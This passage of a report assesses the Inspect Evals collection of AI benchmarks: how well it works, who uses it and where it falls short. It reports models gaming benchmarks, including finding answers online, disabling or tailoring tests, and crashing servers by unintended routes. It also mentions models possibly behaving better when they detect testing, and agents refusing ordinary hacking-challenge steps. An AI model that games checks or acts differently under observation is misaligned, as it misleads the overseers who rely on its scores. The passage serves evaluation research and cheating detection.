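A model's score also depends on elicitation, the tester's effort to get the best performance out of it. A tester can rewrite the prompt for a particular model or run the model in a better agent. There are far too many options to try them all, and the best one differs between models.

Abbas and colleagues decided to compare models without any such tuning. This keeps the procedure consistent, uses fewer resources, and avoids accusations that the tester worked harder on a favoured model. But an untuned prompt may happen to suit one model better than another. For instance, some models write a plan in one message and act on it in the next, so they reach a message limit sooner than models that do both in one message.

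The scores may also understate what the models can do. That matters most for dangerous capabilities, since someone who wants to misuse a model has reason to tune the prompt. A low score on 3CB with the default prompt is weak evidence that a model can't hack. A tester who needs a better estimate can replace the solver without editing the evaluation's code, but should report the result separately from the untuned scores.

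### Checking the transcripts

In a capture-the-flag task, a model that finds the flag in a file left there by mistake gets the same score as one that breaks into the system. The first model's score follows the scorer's rule but doesn't measure hacking skill. Failures caused by broken tools are also misleading.

Inspect Evals provides five scanners, which use a companion program, Inspect Scout, to look for such problems in transcripts:

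| Scanner | What it detects | What it puts in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| `outcome_summary` | Nothing specific; it summarises why the model succeeded or failed | Neither result by itself |
| `external_failure` | Network faults, rate limits, CAPTCHAs or missing software | A failure |
| `formatting_failure` | A correct answer in the wrong format | A failure |
| `reward_hacking_success` | Success through a trick or some other unintended route | A success |
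| `ethical_refusal` | Failure because the model refused on ethical or safety grounds | A failure, in a test of ability |

The last row depends on the purpose of the test. A refusal in Cybench hides how skilled the model is, whereas AgentHarm measures whether the model refuses.

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) reports unexpectedly low scores on the Inspect Evals version of Cybench, with each challenge run ten times. In some transcripts, the agent had declined key steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" found a few refusals but missed others, because models refuse in many ways. The researchers therefore had a language model read each transcript and sort it into one of four categories, from no refusal to a persistent refusal to try. The language model had to read the whole transcript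 because an agent may refuse at first and then do the task anyway.

Testers will need to write additional scanners for some evaluations. Dubois and colleagues mention that AgentHarm's error messages used to show the model a file path containing the word "benchmark". A model may behave better than usual if it detects that it is being tested, and none of the five default scanners checks for this.

Inspect Evals advises scanning at least 100 samples. If a model cheats in 1% of its attempts, a scan of 100 samples has a 63% chance of finding at least one case, provided the scanner recognises it.

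Scanners make mistakes too. Dubois and colleagues found that theirs sometimes continued the hacking challenge instead of grading the transcript, and they warn that scanners can report things that aren't there. They recommend making the scanner cite the passage it relies on and comparing its verdicts with a person's on a varied set of transcripts. That set should include some transcripts the scanner didn't flag, to reveal any cases it missed. Anyone who switches the scanner to a different language model has to repeat the comparison.

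## What outside testers gain from it and where it falls short

### Who uses it

In 2025, Arcadia Impact named several organisations that used the collection for safety testing, including AISI; METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI models work on their own; the research institute RAND; and AISI's US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Some users compare models, while others run a familiar benchmark before a testing exercise to check their set-up. If a new model scores far below its published result, it may be connected incorrectly. Researchers also measure how much a better prompt or agent raises a score, or alter an evaluation to study whether models notice that they are being tested.

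The evidence that the collection is useful is mostly testimonials. Five AISI employees praised it in Arcadia's funding appeal, but AISI was paying for the project. Nobody from METR, RAND or CAISI gave a statement. In the testimonials, Joe Skinner valued having the same infrastructure across experiments, and Ole Jorgensen used the collection to test ideas about new models quickly. Michael Schmatz wrote that the Autonomous Systems team "used to" run the collection's general capability tests quite a bit, which suggests that the team had cut back.

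Published research is better evidence, though many papers name only Inspect and not the collection. Dubois and colleagues used the collection's version of Cybench in their study of refusals. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) used the collection's version of GAIA to test how much a score depends on the solver. Starace, an independent researcher, kept the scorer and default solver unchanged and wrote two more solvers. One divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and the other writes a full plan before using any tools. Five models attempted 139 questions three times with each solver, and 5,907 of the 6,255 planned runs finished.

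On the harder questions, the choice of solver changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 percentage points, and the collection's default solver did worst. (The gap was 14 points if runs spoiled by a software fault counted as failures.) GPT-5.5's score changed by only 6 points. Using the default solver for both models, instead of each model's best solver, would therefore have lowered Opus's score by about 22 points relative to GPT-5.5's. Some of the difference may come from the tools, because the default solver had a web browser and the other two had a search tool.

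The collection let one person run a large experiment without first building a scorer for GAIA or a baseline agent, but its default score was a poor measure of what Opus could do.

### Did CAISI build on the collection's Cybench?

Cybench's challenges come from four hacking competitions and cover areas such as cryptography, web security and forensics. The Inspect Evals version includes worked solutions for some challenges, which a tester can run to confirm that a challenge is solvable before attributing a failure to the model.

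Schmatz wrote in the appeal that CAISI had based its version of Cybench on the collection's, and linked to a source. CAISI confirms in *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) that it runs evaluations with Inspect, but it doesn't say where its Cybench code came from, either there or in its December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model. The Kimi evaluation refers readers to an earlier report on DeepSeek's models for its methods. Schmatz's claim is probably true, because he worked on AISI's cyber team and was well placed to know.

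CAISI's published results cover all 40 challenges. According to Inspect Evals' *Cybench*, the maintainers removed one called `motp` in March 2026 because of its software licence. For a model that had solved 30 of the 40, removing `motp` would change the score from 75% to 74.4% if the model had solved it, or to 76.9% if it hadn't.

### What CAISI found in its transcripts

In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman reported that CAISI had searched its old evaluation transcripts for cheating. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it is implemented, in a way that invalidates the measurement. CAISI's *Background* explains that only the evaluator's intent matters, so a model can cheat by this definition without breaking a stated rule.

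Three language models reviewed the transcripts. CAISI gave them examples of what did and didn't count as cheating, along with the task's original score and intended solution. Each reviewer rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported cases that averaged at least 5. People then checked every case in which cheating had succeeded. The reviewers could still have missed some, so the rates are lower bounds:

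| Benchmark | How models cheated | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found flags or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up a newer version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code to suit the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's internal version) | Caused the required effect without using the intended vulnerability | 4.8% |

These averages hide differences between models. All five cases of disabled checks or test-specific code that CAISI found on SWE-bench Verified came from o4-mini. It tried 498 tasks once each, so it successfully cheated this way on 1% of them. On Cybench, GPT-5 found answers online three times and o3 once, while none of the older or weaker models succeeded. More capable models may well find answers this way more often. Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. Every model tried to guess a Cybench flag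 at least once, and none guessed correctly.

In CVE-Bench, a model has to attack a server through a known security flaw. On one task, GPT-4o was supposed to send a specially written request to trap the server in an endless loop. Instead, it sent a stream of random data until the server stopped responding, and the scorer counted this as a success. Several models found the same loopholes in the same tasks, so anyone else running those tasks with the same scorer could have got inflated scores. In CAISI's December results, Opus 4 led GPT-5 on CVE-Bench by only 66.7% to 65.6%, a gap that a few undeserved successes could create.

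CAISI's version of CVE-Bench isn't public, so its 4.8% rate doesn't apply directly to the version in Inspect Evals. The benchmark's developers have since closed several loopholes in their own code. Inspect Evals' *CVEBench* warns that the collection's version branched off from the original, which has changed since, so a tester should check whether the collection's version has the fixes.

The Cybench evidence is more directly relevant to the collection. CAISI found that agents had read a solution accidentally left in a configuration file. If CAISI started from the collection's code, other users may have had the same leak, but CAISI doesn't say whether the file was in the code it started from.

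Whether a model can find answers online depends more on the tester's settings. The collection's Cybench documentation names both Docker and Kubernetes as the default sandbox, but the task itself defaults to Docker. The Docker sandbox has unrestricted network access, and testers must set an option to acknowledge the risk before using it. With Kubernetes, they can limit which websites the model can reach. Two testers could therefore run the same code and give their models very different chances of finding answers online.

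CAISI has changed its own settings since the review. In *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, it reports that it now runs coding evaluations offline and limits cyber evaluations to package installation and approved websites. It also rewrote its prompts, and now tells models attempting CVE-Bench that crashing the server by an unintended route counts as a failure.

### What users complained about in 2025

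In June 2025, Arcadia Impact interviewed more than a dozen researchers and engineers from organisations including AISI, Apollo Research and the research group Epoch AI. In September, six AISI employees and two from CAISI sent detailed feedback on Inspect Evals. Arcadia grouped the reported problems under quality, configurability, reliability and scale. Arcadia cited these problems when arguing for more funding, but it had little reason to invent faults in its own product.

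Users didn't trust the quality of the implementations, so they repeated the checks themselves, the kind of duplicated work the collection was supposed to prevent. They reported crashes, badly configured tools, undetected cheating and faulty datasets. By early 2026 the maintainers required extra documentation, which should have helped, but this requirement doesn't apply to the register, where the project describes its quality checks as "fairly minimal".

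The maintainers have made more progress on configurability. Users had complained that they often had to edit the source code to change a scorer, solver or sandbox. The project now has a standard for adjustable settings, and since June 2026 its Cybench task has accepted any sandbox provider that works with Inspect.

Reliability has also improved. *What Does an Evaluation License?* (Qin and Tong, 2026) examined a snapshot of the package with 129 evaluations and excluded only four for relying on a download that could change without notice. One was OSWorld, which fetched a set of fonts from a changing source. Software libraries remain a weak point because evaluations in the package still share them.

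There is less sign of progress on scale. Users wanted to run hundreds of copies in parallel but had trouble coordinating them and handling errors. A wider choice of sandboxes should help, and the UK AI Security Institute now explains how to copy downloaded datasets to machines without network access. But only some of CVE-Bench's 40 vulnerabilities work in the Kubernetes sandbox, which is designed for large runs.

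### Does it standardise measurement?

When the UK AI Security Institute launched the collection in 2024, it described the project as an initial step towards solving problems such as the lack of shared standards of measurement. Testers who use the same task version and settings benefit from having the same questions, prompts and scorer. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) shows how much scores can differ between evaluation packages. It tested one small model with three packages, using nominally the same settings and 300 questions per benchmark. The model's scores differed by up to 21.7 points on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, and 22.7 points on BBQ, a test of social bias.

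The packages measured different things. For TruthfulQA, one calculated how likely the model was to produce each full answer, while the Inspect version compared the letters A to D. Li and colleagues don't say whether their Inspect tasks came from Inspect Evals, so the result shows the general problem but doesn't establish an error in the collection.

Inspect users can now meet this problem without leaving Inspect. Harbor is a separate framework for testing agents, and Inspect Harbor lets people run its benchmarks through Inspect. Several benchmarks therefore appear twice in the UK AI Security Institute's catalogue:

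| Benchmark | Inspect Evals | Inspect Harbor |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 samples, agent | 500 samples, agent |
| DS-1000 (data science programming) | 1,000 samples, written answer | 1,000 samples, agent |
| Frontier-CS (open-ended computer science problems) | 238 samples | 172 samples, algorithm problems only |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance software jobs) | 460 samples | 463 samples |

The catalogue doesn't give any model's scores on both versions of these benchmarks. Scores on DS-1000 could easily differ, because an agent can run its code and correct mistakes before it submits an answer. The catalogue does compare Harbor's version of RExBench, a test of how well agents extend AI research, with the original. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 100% on both versions of one task. On the other, it scored 100% against 66.7%, a difference of one failed run, since there were only three runs each.

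The evidence for SWE-bench Verified is only indirect. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites independent monitoring in which changing only the agent moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Scores from the two implementations might differ by as much if their default agents differ, and by less if a tester uses the same agent in both.

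Implementations of the same benchmark can also differ in how they handle timeouts and internet access. *Rollout Cards* (2026) examined four other implementations of SWE-bench and found that a Docker timeout during testing could count as a failure, drop out of the total or lead to a successful retry. CAISI had been allowing internet access on SWE-bench Verified while others hadn't, and learned this only by reading their transcripts. Inspect Harbor has two versions of SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of 731 software tasks. One is described as blocking access to GitHub and to the code's later history, but the other's description doesn't mention either restriction.

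Testers who agree on what the models did can still rank them differently, depending on how they calculate the scores. AgentDojo tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it works with. Using the published method, Qin and Tong found that attacks succeeded 20.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 27.2% against GPT-4o-mini. A different calculation, which takes the agent's usefulness into account, gave 32.0% for Gemini and 19.7% for GPT-4o-mini. Claude 3.5 was the most resistant by either method. Qin and Tong considered the usefulness calculation plausible but disputed, so the reversal doesn't prove the published ranking wrong.

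Researchers checked whether the preserved evidence for 124 evaluations in the collection was enough to reconstruct a past result without running the models again. It was enough for only 14. Common problems among the other 110 were evidence not linked to a particular claim, missing results for the models being compared, and missing decisions by grading models. These evaluations may still run properly, and the missing evidence may exist elsewhere, but a new run can't establish what happened in an earlier one.

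Shared logs would help. In 2025, Abbas and colleagues called for a database of trusted results, partly so that organisations wouldn't keep paying to repeat the same tests. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes a community repository that can convert Inspect logs to a common format while keeping details such as the grading model and its instructions.

### Shared errors and narrower measurement

Abbas and colleagues warned that a central collection could become a single point of failure. Studies that share its mistakes may agree with each other and give false reassurance. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (2026) describes a hidden mistake in another package, whose BBQ task made a fixed assumption about which answers meant "unknown". The task misclassified more than 8,000 answers when someone ran it on a dataset with a different layout.

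Sharing code helps fix faults that people notice, such as a crash, because more people examine the code and one repair helps everyone who updates. But a believable wrong score may not prompt anyone to look. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* recommends checking results against an independent reference. The duplicates in Inspect Harbor make scores harder to compare, but they could serve as such a reference if somebody ran both versions on the same model and investigated the differences.

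Abbas and colleagues also feared "evaluation monocultures", in which everyone runs the same tests and misses the same abilities, and added that standardisation might discourage new methods. The maintainers' old preference for well-known benchmarks increased the risk of a monoculture. The register reduces it by accepting unpublished evaluations, and users can adapt any evaluation or write their own. CAISI writes its own, such as CTF-Archive-Diamond, which has 285 difficult hacking challenges chosen from a university's training platform. Smaller teams may not have the staff to do this, so they are more likely to rely on existing evaluations.

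### Training on public tests

AI developers can train models on public test questions, deliberately or by accident. A model may then score well by reproducing answers from its training data. Running the test offline doesn't prevent this, since it only stops the model from looking up answers during the test.

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, shows why testers worry about models training on public tests. The developer placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks. But it scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on a software engineering benchmark that CAISI created and considered uncontaminated. Training on public tests could explain the gap, or the benchmarks could measure different skills.

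Jay, the collection's head of technology and standards, suggested that anyone publishing an evaluation should ask, "Would I be okay if frontier AI companies trained on this". For advanced mathematics the answer might be no, because the test could help companies improve that ability faster than the author would like. An author might want companies to train on a test of moral reasoning under uncertainty. The question is sensible to ask before publication, but it doesn't make scores on older public benchmarks more trustworthy.

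Abbas and colleagues favour private test sets, with a trusted, shared procedure for using them. In 2025 benchmark developers each restricted access in their own way, so the maintainers had trouble getting results on private questions. Private tests are also harder for outsiders to check. CAISI has kept private its PortBench test, which measures how well models translate programs between languages, so other testers can't search its code for loopholes like those in CVE-Bench.
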